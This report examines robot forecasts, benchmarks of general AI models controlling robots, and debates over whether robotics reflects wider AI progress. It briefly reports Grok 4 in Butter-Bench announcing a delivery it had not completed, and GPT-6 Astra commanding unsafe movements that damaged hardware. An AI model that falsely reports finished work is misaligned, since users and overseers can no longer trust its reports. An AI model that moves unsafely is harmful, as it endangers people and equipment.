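| What is the most drone deliveries anyone will count in one year before 2031? | 500 million | 12 |
| What share of precision reducers will Chinese makers ship by the end of 2030? | 67% | 11 |

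Only the house question is directly about what robots can do. The military questions depend on wars, and company valuations can run far ahead of products. Activant Capital's *Robots* (2026) notes that Figure had shipped about 150 robots when investors valued it at $39 billion, slightly more than the value of FANUC, which has installed over a million robots. Another question in the series, on whether robots will spread widely through American homes before 2033, has 18 forecasters.

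The estimates are unstable because there are few forecasters. The probability of the $500 billion project shifted by nine percentage points in one week. On a separate Metaculus question, 19 people gave an estimate of August 13, 2030 for when robots on sale will be able to assemble a PC without help. This is four months after the date for general AI, although a PC has fewer and larger parts than a model Ferrari. The dates are compatible because a robot on sale must meet a higher standard than one lucky demonstration, but the difference could also be due to who happened to answer.

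Metaculus forecasters can be accurate about measured quantities. On another of exmateriae's questions, they predicted that Americans would spend $15.3 billion online on Cyber Monday 2026, and Adobe reported $15.6 billion. This is weak evidence that their robot forecasts are accurate, because the robot questions have much longer horizons and vaguer outcomes.

Another Metaculus question is whether a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will be on sale for less than $20,000 before 2030. The estimated probability rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. Many robots already cost less than $20,000, so the answer depends on what counts as "general-purpose" and as learning a task. Forecasters list uncertainty about the resolution criteria among the factors that make a yes more likely, presumably because a lenient judge could accept a robot that learns one simple task.

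Forecasts also reflect other evidence about robots. Forecasters on both the PC question and the $20,000 question cite the same April 2026 announcement by Physical Intelligence as a reason for optimism. Someone who raises their estimate because of that announcement, and again because the Metaculus forecast went up, counts the same evidence twice.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecards

Most forecasts about robots have not yet come due, but Rodney Brooks published dated predictions on January 1, 2018 and has been scoring them since. He promised to review them every year until 2050. Brooks built humanoids at MIT, co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, and now has a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he is both an expert and a competitor of the humanoid makers. In most of his predictions, he wrote that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. The table draws on *Predictions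 Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) and his mid-2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Prediction from 2018 | Date | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A new "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | correct (language models, 2023) |
| Conversational agent with long-term context, in use | 2025 | too optimistic |
| Robot that carries a package from a van into a house, lab demo | not before 2025 | correct, still none |
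| The same robot, in use | not before 2028 | correct, called early |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | not before 2028 | correct, called early |
| Robot that can get around almost any American home, lab demo | not before 2026 | still none |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | open |

Brooks concludes that he was slightly too optimistic overall, even though many readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic. His record is good evidence against the people who promised these machines sooner. It is weaker evidence that he can predict when something will happen, because a "no earlier than" prediction stays correct however late the event happens. A forecaster who had predicted "not before 2100" for every item in the table would have been wrong only about language models.

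Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. On an ordinary reading this looks wrong, because Waymo already gives half a million rides a week. He classes these taxis as "hemming and hawing", a category for achievements that resemble the prediction but are not what companies promised, since people still help the cars remotely. But he counts the same cars as driverless when he scores his prediction that 50 large cities would not have such services before 2028, and by that standard the 2032 prediction has failed.

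Brooks's newest robotics prediction will be harder to score. He thinks developers are collecting the wrong data to teach dexterity, and he expects the dexterity of robots in use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He adds that it may improve markedly and still be pathetic. The prediction doesn't include a test, such as the share of ordinary objects a robot hand can pick up and turn over, so Brooks and a humanoid maker could both claim to have been right.

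Other experts have been too pessimistic. The creator of the robot challenges says in Scientific American that he "wildly underestimated what's possible with vision-only and simple manipulators". He had expected using a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone. Doing these tasks dependably is much harder than doing them at all, though, and according to Rivière and Denain, the company's success rate across his challenges averaged only about 52%.

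### Forecasts of robot numbers

Sales forecasts are easier to check, and one was far too low while another looks too high. ABI Research's *Humanoid Robot Market Value* predicted shipments of 1,000 humanoids in 2025, but at least 13,000 were shipped. Bank of America projected 90,000 for 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Counterpoint counted just over 38,000 in the first nine months, so makers would need to ship about 52,000 in the last three to meet that projection. That is more than three times as many as they shipped in the third quarter.

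A forecast could have predicted humanoid robot production correctly and still misjudged how useful the robots would be. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* describes both outcomes in its title. The State of AI report's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* describes the opposite mistake. It concludes that the report's publishers judged the product correctly but misjudged investment, which roughly doubled to $3 billion in 2025.

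Companies' own targets have been much too high. Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoid robots, has a factory with a stated target of 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that it makes between 150 and 500, at most a twentieth of the target.

Brooks also cites the head of a humanoid company who expects the robots to be in 10% of American households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030. Bank of America expects annual worldwide shipments to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, which would total about 2.4 million over the five years if shipments grew at a constant percentage rate. The executive's forecast therefore requires more than five times as many humanoids in American homes alone as the bank's forecast, which is already overoptimistic, implies for the whole world.

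## How general AI models affect robot ability

Forecasts of robot ability depend partly on guesses about how much robots gain when general AI models improve. General models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude, learn mostly from text, code and images, and people use them for almost anything a computer can do. They can help a robot in four ways: by providing the vision and language abilities of a robot model, by planning a task while another system moves the robot, by writing control code or training a policy, or by controlling the robot directly, choosing each position the gripper moves to. Progress in general models may help robots a lot in some of these ways and only a little in others.

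### The argument that the link is weak

*How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (August 2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that robotics is "only weakly coupled" to progress in the most capable general models. Robot models often use a small vision-language model to recognize objects and interpret instructions. Physical Intelligence's π0 used an open one with 3 billion parameters, and Figure's Helix uses one with 7 billion. Once that model can reliably identify a mug on a table, a more capable one won't help the robot grip it. Robot developers therefore concentrate on movement data, and a new general model usually makes little difference to them.

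The robot model π0.5 cleaned rooms almost as well when it was trained without web data. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* cites an Epoch AI finding that the largest models for handling objects were trained with about 1% as much computing power as leading AI models in other fields. Robot ability seems to be limited by a lack of data.

Small models are faster, so a developer might choose one even if a larger model would be more capable. Google's RT-2, which *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) calls the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics, is an example of this tradeoff. Google made it by further training an existing language model with vision on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, was the most capable (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*), but it needed four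 AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second.

The full version of *How frontier AI models could leapfrog*, by ameliakmichael, also suggests how the link between general models and robot ability could suddenly become strong. General models might become capable and fast enough to control robots, probably by calling ready-made movement policies at first. They might also help researchers train robot models by building realistic simulations, extracting movements from existing video or inventing better training methods. None of this would necessarily require much new data from real robots, so robot ability could jump soon after the release of a new general model, and anyone extrapolating from today's robot data would miss it.

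ameliakmichael is not sure that this will happen. Robots may need data that only slow work such as teleoperation can provide, and coding agents had not yet sped up robotics much, which may be a sign of that. Ordinary robot models could also become very good before general models make a difference.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 17 days after FAI published the essay.

### A robot that passes the butter

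In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) at Andon Labs tested planning separately from movement. They used a simple wheeled robot with no arms, which takes almost no skill to move. A language model chose actions such as driving to a point on a map, taking a photo or messaging a person. The six tasks were finding packages by the door, working out which bag held butter, noticing that the customer had moved, waiting until the customer confirmed taking the butter, planning a long route in short legs, and completing a full delivery. Each model attempted each task five times. For comparison, three people steered the robot with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

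The people succeeded 95% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40% of the time, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 37% and GPT-5 at 30%. None of the six models ever both detected that the customer had moved and asked for their new location. In one attempt, Grok 4 announced the delivery and drove back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have picked up the butter.

These results qualify FAI's premise that existing models are good enough for their part of the work. Sharrock and colleagues agree that current demonstrations depend more on movement than on planning. The premise is plausible for folding a towel on a table, where movement is the hard part, but it wasn't true of running an errand in a house with people in it.

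Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics divides the work between a planner and a vision-language-action model. According to *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (Tsui, Fang and Hwu, 2026), the planner, Gemini Robotics-ER (for "embodied reasoning"), began as a version of Gemini 2.0 with a better grasp of space and time. On Butter-Bench, its successor ER 1.5 had 8 successes out of 30 (27%), compared with 12 out of 30 for the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that training for embodied reasoning did not improve practical intelligence. The evidence is weak, because the difference is only four successes and Google may have built ER 1.5 on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, which responds about as fast.

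Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Butter-Bench with 2026 models. The closest newer evidence on navigation is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a November test in which general models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. Navigation may no longer be much of a problem, at least in simulation, but this test doesn't show whether a model would notice that a chair is empty.

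### Programming a robot dog

General models have most clearly improved robot ability by writing code. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) randomly split eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams that tried to program four-legged robots to fetch beach balls. Only one team could use Claude. That team took about half as long, and it was the only one to make much progress towards fully autonomous fetching. Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the work alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

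Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the job to Claude Opus 4.7 ten months later, in a follow-up also called *Project Fetch*. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. The table shows the time for the four tasks that both human teams had completed.

| Who did the work | Time for four tasks |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes |
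| Claude Opus 4.7 alone (average of three trials) | under 10 minutes |

The comparison is with two small teams of beginners, and specialists would surely have been faster. Still, Claude improved a lot, from failing to connect to the robot to finishing these tasks in minutes. Anthropic had not made a concerted effort to improve its models' robot skills, so this gain came from general progress.

Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but with too little control. The human volunteers had succeeded by steering the robot by hand, nudging the ball and correcting each error as they saw it. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked, so the robot was capable of the task.

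General models also do well at writing robot code in other tests. A system called CaP-Agent0 matched or beat human-written code on four of seven robot tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had models balance a pendulum, make a simple robot hop and keep a pinball in the air. Nearly all the models did worse when they trained a policy than when they wrote a program, partly because training also required them to design the environment and the reward. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor.

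### Direct control before and after GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, general models were still very poor at controlling a robot arm directly. Berman and colleagues gave them a simulated arm and kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove, and the models succeeded in 0 to 5.5% of attempts. Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it had a simple tool for pointing a cursor at the camera image and reading off the object and its distance. Much of the difficulty was therefore in judging where things were.

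In September, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks, with 50 attempts at each, in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*. Astra looked at images from three cameras and chose a target position for one or both grippers. Ordinary software with no trained policy calculated the joint movements, and Astra then saw the result and chose the next target. It succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, more than any of the 40 public policies on the leaderboard. Astra had no training on these tasks but, unlike the other policies, it received a written description of each task and its scoring stages.

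GPT-5.5 scored 0.9% with the same software, so Astra's success can't be due to the interface. A new general model raised the success rate about 25-fold.

The results on real robots were worse. Zhang and colleagues stopped those trials because Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which damaged hardware.

XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, tested two versions of Astra on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%.

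Chinese financial media presented this result as a reason to buy shares. 中财网's *GPT-6.2 Astra能力跃升 具身智能商业化加速* (2026) cites it alongside a score of 79 on AA-Robotics, Artificial Analysis' test with physical arms, up from the previous model's 69. It also cites brokers who argue that better general models make AI companies more likely to build their own robots, and that makers of robot parts will benefit. The tests are evidence about software and do not show that demand for robot parts will rise. Better software could even reduce the need for new machines. In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), Isola, a researcher at MIT, points out that a general model running in the cloud could control any robot with an internet connection, without new sensors or motors.

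### Planning and dexterity

GPT-6 Astra led RoboDojo because of its task understanding rather than its movement skill. The table compares its success rates with those of DM0.5, the best public robot policy.

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Varied objects and surroundings | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
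| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Astra solved an equation with blocks in 40% of attempts, which no publicly available robot policy ever did. But it never inserted tubes into a rack, a task DM0.5 completed in 59% of attempts. Astra also failed every attempt at tic-tac-toe. A model this capable can certainly play the game, so it presumably had trouble handling the pieces.

The 31% for open-ended instructions is the most important figure in the table because robot policies had shown so little ability to do new tasks. A general model gives robots some of that ability, at least when the movements are simple.

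机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes a test on a real robot arm in which GPT-6 Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The instructions are equally easy to understand, but the puzzle piece must be placed much more precisely than the block, which can be a few centimeters off and still land in the bowl.

Zhang and colleagues found that showing Astra one example of each task before it tried lowered its success rate from 22.9% to 17.9% when the example included pictures, and to 12.9% when it was text only. An example adds little if the model can already identify the right steps, and Astra may also have copied positions from an example in which the objects were in different places.

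Some robot failures that look like clumsiness come from missing knowledge. On RoboColiseum, a simulated test of four general models, one model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. After being instructed to hold it by the handles, the robot lifted it properly with both hands. All four models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, beat specialized policies at following instructions and understanding space, but lost to a specialized policy called Paimon at tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

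Because the two kinds of model have different strengths, they may work better together. Berman and colleagues tried three tasks that a specialized policy could never complete alone, and Mythos Preview completed a significant share of them by supervising the policy. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) paired Astra with π0.5 on a selection of RoboDojo tasks and reached 48%. Astra corrected the choice of target and moved the gripper into a good starting position before π0.5 took over.

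By November, general models had become more dexterous too. In XDOF's tests, success at picking up bread with tongs rose from 10% with GPT-6 Astra to 90% with GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 attempts. Better planning alone can't explain this, because cloth changes shape every time the gripper pulls on it.

However, the improvement is uneven. On Artificial Analysis' simulated humanoid, each model had five practice attempts at a task and could keep its notes and code for the ten scored attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scored attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart and playing a toy piano. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

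### Ten seconds per decision

GPT-6.2 Astra takes 10.1 seconds on average to choose its next movements in XDOF's tests, down from 15 for GPT-6 Astra. π0.7 revises its plan two or three times a second, 20 to 30 times faster than GPT-6.2 Astra. The delay doesn't matter much when a robot is working on a knot, which stays as it is between movements, but it is too long for the robot to catch a glass that has started to slip.

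Legged robots need even quicker reactions. Berman and colleagues calculate that keeping one upright takes about 83 decisions a second, whereas general models make fewer than one every two seconds, even without reasoning. The researchers paused the simulation while the models generated each decision, so the results show what the models could do if they were fast enough. 机器之心 describes an attempt to have Astra directly control a four-legged robot's walk. The attempt lasted five seconds.

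Cost is another obstacle. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, reports that completing one of the hardest tasks on a real-robot benchmark costs about $115 and takes about 30 minutes. The best general model finishes only one such task in ten, so each attempt costs around $11.50 and takes three minutes. Playground projects that the cost per completed task will fall to $12 within a year if recent progress continues. The drop would come entirely from fewer failures, and $12 is still a lot for three minutes of work.

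In the Galbot Team's tests, Astra used about 22.6 million tokens (the pieces of text and images a model processes) per attempt when it controlled the robot alone, and 12.5 million when it worked with a specialized policy trained to handle the movements. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra won't "just take over everything", because it is slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. Williams adds that a robot would still need a small model on board in case the internet connection failed. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement.

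### Does the weak-coupling argument survive?

Playground combines results from many benchmarks into one index and rates each model by its odds of outscoring π0. For two years, the leading model's odds doubled about every five months. Since September they have doubled every five weeks, but most of the jump came from Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were released within eight days of each other. Specialized robot models, including those that contain a small general model, have stayed on the slower trend. If they benefited quickly from advances in general models, their progress should have sped up too, although three months is a short time to train a new robot model.

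The argument fails for code, and had arguably failed before FAI published it, since Opus 4.7 programmed the robot dog in June. For direct control, it was out of date within three weeks of publication. The essay did predict that such a gain could come suddenly and without robot data. There is much less evidence for its other suggestion, that general models would transform how developers train robots. 机器之心 describes a researcher who had Astra rebuild a real scene in a simulator from a robot's recordings, but that doesn't show that a policy trained in the simulator would work on the real robot.

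The new ability has not reached much paid work either. Dyna's laundry robots, for example, run on the company's own models. Companies are adding general models to commercial robots mainly as planners. Epoch AI reports that Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models for planning, and that Elon Musk has described a similar role for Grok in Tesla's Optimus.

It is also unclear how much of the autumn jump came from general progress. Across 21 language models, Playground finds a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding skill and robot skill, so the two usually rise together. But GPT-6.2 Astra is rated 382 points above what its coding scores predict, which corresponds to about nine times the predicted odds of success. Playground says AI companies have probably started training their general models specifically for robots, though its data can't confirm this.

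Google's models may be a better guide to how much general progress contributes to robot ability. The average coding percentile rose by 20 points from Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 7 from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet Carbon's robot rating rose by only 70 points, which multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5, while GPT-6.2 Astra's rose by 317, which multiplies them by about six. If OpenAI did train Astra on robot data, much of its gain is ordinary robotics progress within a general model.

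## Whether robot trends are evidence of wider AI progress

GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics and robotics from the same autumn look very different. The model beat every public robot policy on RoboDojo's simulated tasks, but it is better known for mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that it has also produced proofs that a computer can check.

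| What GPT-6 Astra attempted | Result |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games | 99.9% |
| RoboDojo's simulated tasks, overall | 22.5% |
| RoboDojo's simulated precision tasks | 4% |
| Fitting a round puzzle piece into its slot with a real arm | 2 of 20 |

A model's intellectual and physical abilities can therefore differ widely. This is compatible with Playground's finding that coding skill and robot skill usually rise together, because every model could still be years more advanced at programming than at handling objects.

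People who accept all these results still disagree about what robots can tell us about AI as a whole.

### Physical skill as a test of intelligence

On one view, physical competence is among the hardest tests of general intelligence. A well-known example is the coffee test, usually attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. It must find the kitchen, work out how a strange coffee maker opens, guess where the owner keeps the filters and cope if the water spills, all without having been trained on that particular kitchen. Most teenagers can do this, and on this view an AI that can't isn't general, even if it does well in exams.

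The absence of such a robot would then count against claims like the one OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made when the company released GPT-6 Astra. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that Brockman ended a press briefing with those words. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

Some robot failures look like failures of intelligence. The robot in Butter-Bench didn't need hands, yet none of the models controlling it both noticed that the customer had moved and asked where they had gone. But models also make this kind of mistake without robots. Huxiu describes an AI-run shop in San Francisco that fell behind on the rent, approved leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months.

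The main problem with the coffee test is that a machine can fail it for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. A person who can't use their hands would fail it without being any less intelligent, and a robot with a bad gripper might fail it whatever model controlled it. This makes failure hard to interpret, although passing would be impressive. A fairer test of intelligence would have the AI direct a human helper who does only what they are told. If an AI that failed the original test can get the coffee made this way, it lacks control of movement.

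### Definitions that leave out the body

Whether a physically clumsy AI can count as general depends partly on how "general" is defined. Huxiu compares four definitions and considers them incompatible. The table also includes the Metaculus question, which requires an AI to assemble a model Ferrari.

| Source of the definition | What it measures | Is bodily skill necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | economically valuable work | unclear |
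| François Chollet, an AI researcher | efficiency in learning | no |
| Google DeepMind | a profile of cognitive abilities | no |
| Anthropic | acceleration of research | no |
| Metaculus | several tests, including assembly | yes |

OpenAI's charter, which Franzen quotes, describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An AI that does no physical work could meet this description if desk work makes up more than half of the total value, but it is not obvious that it does. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and nurses have to lift patients and put in drips.

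Two people can agree on every fact about robots and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because they may define AGI differently. A robot's failure to load a dishwasher disproves a claim of AGI under the Metaculus conditions but is irrelevant under Anthropic's definition. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, writes that the term's meaning "has slipped". When a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally announcing AGI, he replied that the term was now more of a spiritual concept, tied to the company's mission.

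### Moravec's paradox

Others hold that physical skill is largely separate from reasoning, so slow progress in robotics implies little about the rest of AI. They often cite Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that computers could play checkers like an adult but lacked the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has been refining animals' ability to see, balance and move for hundreds of millions of years, but it has had little time to optimize abstract reasoning, which is very recent. People also misjudge whether reasoning or movement is harder to reproduce, because they feel the effort of solving a chess problem but catch a ball without conscious effort. If Moravec was right, a machine could reason well long before it could tidy a room.

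The usual objection is that the paradox reflects which problems researchers chose to work on, not a law about difficulty. In a hypothetical set of 400 tasks, suppose half are easy for people and half are easy for machines, with no correlation between the two, so each of the four combinations contains 100 tasks. Nobody writes papers about the 100 that are easy for both, such as telling whether a room is dark, and few researchers choose the 100 that are hard for both, such as predicting a revolution. That leaves 100 that are hard only for people, such as multiplying large numbers, and 100 that are hard only for machines, such as folding a shirt. Among these 200, difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are perfectly inversely related, even though they are unrelated across all 400.

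The evolutionary explanation also makes poor predictions within robotics. It implies that walking should be harder to automate than the skilled use of hands, because walking is much older. But Goldberg (2025) writes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that training in simulation works well for robots that walk, fly or do backflips, and is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. The paradox also can't explain why GPT-6 Astra is so much better at putting a block into a bowl than at fitting a puzzle piece, since people find both effortless.

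A better predictor of progress is whether developers can give a system plenty of practice with accurate feedback. Simulators provide that for walking, and software that checks answers provides it for mathematics and code. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports poor results on tasks without such feedback. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require evolutionarily recent, abstract, conscious thought, which should be easy for AI if Moravec's explanation is right.

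Not all the skills that are hard for AI are physical, and slow robots and poor research judgment may partly have the same cause. If they do, a robot's failures are some evidence of a wider limit on what AI can learn when feedback is slow or unreliable. However, the judgment tasks are few, and models are improving at them. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where a year earlier every model was "clearly below".

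### A hundred thousand years of practice

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, centers his argument on robots' lack of practice. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. When he wrote in August 2025, the largest reported robot dataset held about one year of recordings. Many people and robots had collected it in under a year, so at that rate, collecting as much data as a chatbot is trained on would take about 100,000 years.

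Goldberg doubts that simulation or online video can supply the data robots need. Simulated contact is too inaccurate, since an error of less than a millimeter can decide whether a robot holds a glass or drops it. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but recovering exact finger movements from flat images is an unsolved problem. He would rather put robots to work now, use conventional engineering for whatever the learned model can't do reliably, and collect data as they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages, at about seven seconds each. Its robots drop a package a few times an hour.

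He has a commercial interest in this remedy. By his own arithmetic, Ambi's robots would need about 18,000 years to collect 100,000 years of data.

The arithmetic assumes a constant rate, though, and the rate has changed a great deal. At the pace Figure reports for its Index collection, 100,000 years of recordings would take about 48 years to collect. Recordings of people contain no motor commands for a robot, but they are clearly useful, since training on Index greatly improved Figure's results in unfamiliar homes. The arithmetic also assumes that a robot must learn as much from movement data as a chatbot learns from text. A robot model that starts from a vision-language model can already recognize objects such as mugs, so it has less to learn from movement data.

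The data shortage explains slow progress in robotics without implying weak reasoning, so it appeals to people who think the two are separate. But needing so much data may still reflect a weakness in AI. A teenager can learn to fold a fitted sheet from a few demonstrations. If an AI needs thousands of hours, it learns less efficiently, which by Chollet's definition means it has less general intelligence. Defenders can fairly answer that the teenager has had more than a decade of practice with a body, plus whatever evolution supplied. These advantages make the comparison very hard to settle.

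### The sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, who scores his own predictions every year, is more concerned about the kind of data than the amount. He argues that human dexterity relies on a rich sense of touch, whereas developers mostly record video and joint positions. If the recordings leave out the forces on the fingertips, more recordings won't teach a robot how hard to hold an egg. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) also discusses friction and touch among the physical reasons why robotics hasn't had a sudden success like ChatGPT's.

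If Brooks is right, many failures that seem to be caused by bad software are actually caused by missing sensors. But robots have done more without touch sensing than many experts expected, as Physical Intelligence's camera-only work with keys and peanut butter showed. RoboDojo's human operators also completed every real-world task by controlling the robot through a second pair of arms, and most such equipment doesn't let the operator feel what the gripper touches.

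These results show that such tasks can be done without touch. Doing them reliably may still require it, since the RoboDojo operators were highly practiced and Physical Intelligence's robots failed about half the time.

### Late rather than separate

Many developers expect robots to follow the same path as chatbots, only later. The Robot Report names Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia among the technology leaders who expect an approach similar to the one used for chatbots to produce humanoids that can perform surgery, replace factory workers or serve as butlers within a few years. Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor who co-founded Physical Intelligence, argues more carefully that general models provide common sense about the world, and that once robots are useful enough to employ, the data from their work will make them better and lead to more work for them.

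Despite his headline number, Goldberg agrees that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots and surpass the conventional engineering he recommends. He disagrees with Musk and Huang about when this will happen.

If robotics is a few years behind other AI, today's robots are evidence of what general methods could do a few years ago, and their failures are a poor guide to current AI. The weakness of this view is that its supporters can always explain slow progress by assuming a longer delay. It can be tested only if they say how long the delay is, or if someone measures whether robots are improving as fast as other AI did at the same stage.

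### METR's comparison of software and driving

METR attempted a measurement of this kind in July 2025, using what it calls the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes half the time. METR assumes that the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer:

odds of success = e^(β × log₂(h / t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the AI's time horizon, and β is how strongly task length affects success. When t equals h, the odds of success are 1, or a 50% chance. METR found an average β of about 0.6 on its software tasks, so doubling a task's length divides the odds by about 1.8. An AI with a two-hour horizon would succeed at about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks.

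METR applied its time-horizon measure to other published tests wherever it could estimate how long the tasks take people. Horizons in software, science questions and competition mathematics were doubling every two to six months. The horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, was doubling only about every 20 months. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold, while one that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold.

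Computer use supports the view that progress in some fields is only delayed. When METR made its comparison, AI systems that operated a computer through its screen had time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. One reason was inaccurate clicking, since more than 75% of a sample of failed attempts involved a click in the wrong place. But these horizons were growing about as fast as the others, roughly two years behind, whereas driving was falling further behind. By September 2026, OpenAI was calling GPT-6 Astra the best computer-use model in the world, with a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of one of the tests METR had used.

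METR derived the driving figure in a different way from the rest. It took the average distance between disengagements from a website that combines surveys with two apps used by Tesla drivers. It left out software versions with few recorded miles, gave city and highway miles equal weight, and converted distance into time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If a version averaged 360 miles between disengagements (an invented number), that would be 180 miles of each kind:

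180 / 30 + 180 / 60 = 9 hours

The average is not yet a 50% horizon. If failures are equally likely at every moment and come every k hours on average, the chance of driving t hours without one is e^(−t/k). This falls to half at:

t = k × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 × k

Nine hours between disengagements therefore gives a horizon of about 6.2 hours.

### Why the driving figure may mislead

METR notes that Tesla owners might choose to use the driving software only where they know it works. If they began using it on harder roads as it improved, the figures would understate its progress.

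METR considers it a bigger problem that Tesla was probably far behind Waymo, because in the other fields METR tracked the best model at each date. Waymo doesn't publish the data METR would need, but its old California reports allow a rough check. Waymo's distance per disengagement rose from about 5,100 miles in 2016 to 13,219 in 2019, which is just under half a doubling a year. Companies defined disengagements so loosely that these figures are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that the leading company was improving as fast as software.

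A long drive also differs from a long programming task because it mostly repeats what a short drive involves, whereas a week of programming requires planning that an hour of it doesn't. This makes the lengths of the horizons hard to compare, but it matters less when comparing how fast they grow. Doubling a driving horizon halves the failure rate per hour, and doubling a software horizon reduces the odds of failing at any given task by a factor of about 1.8, which is nearly the same improvement.

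A field's time horizon can also double quickly because longer tasks in that range are barely harder. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

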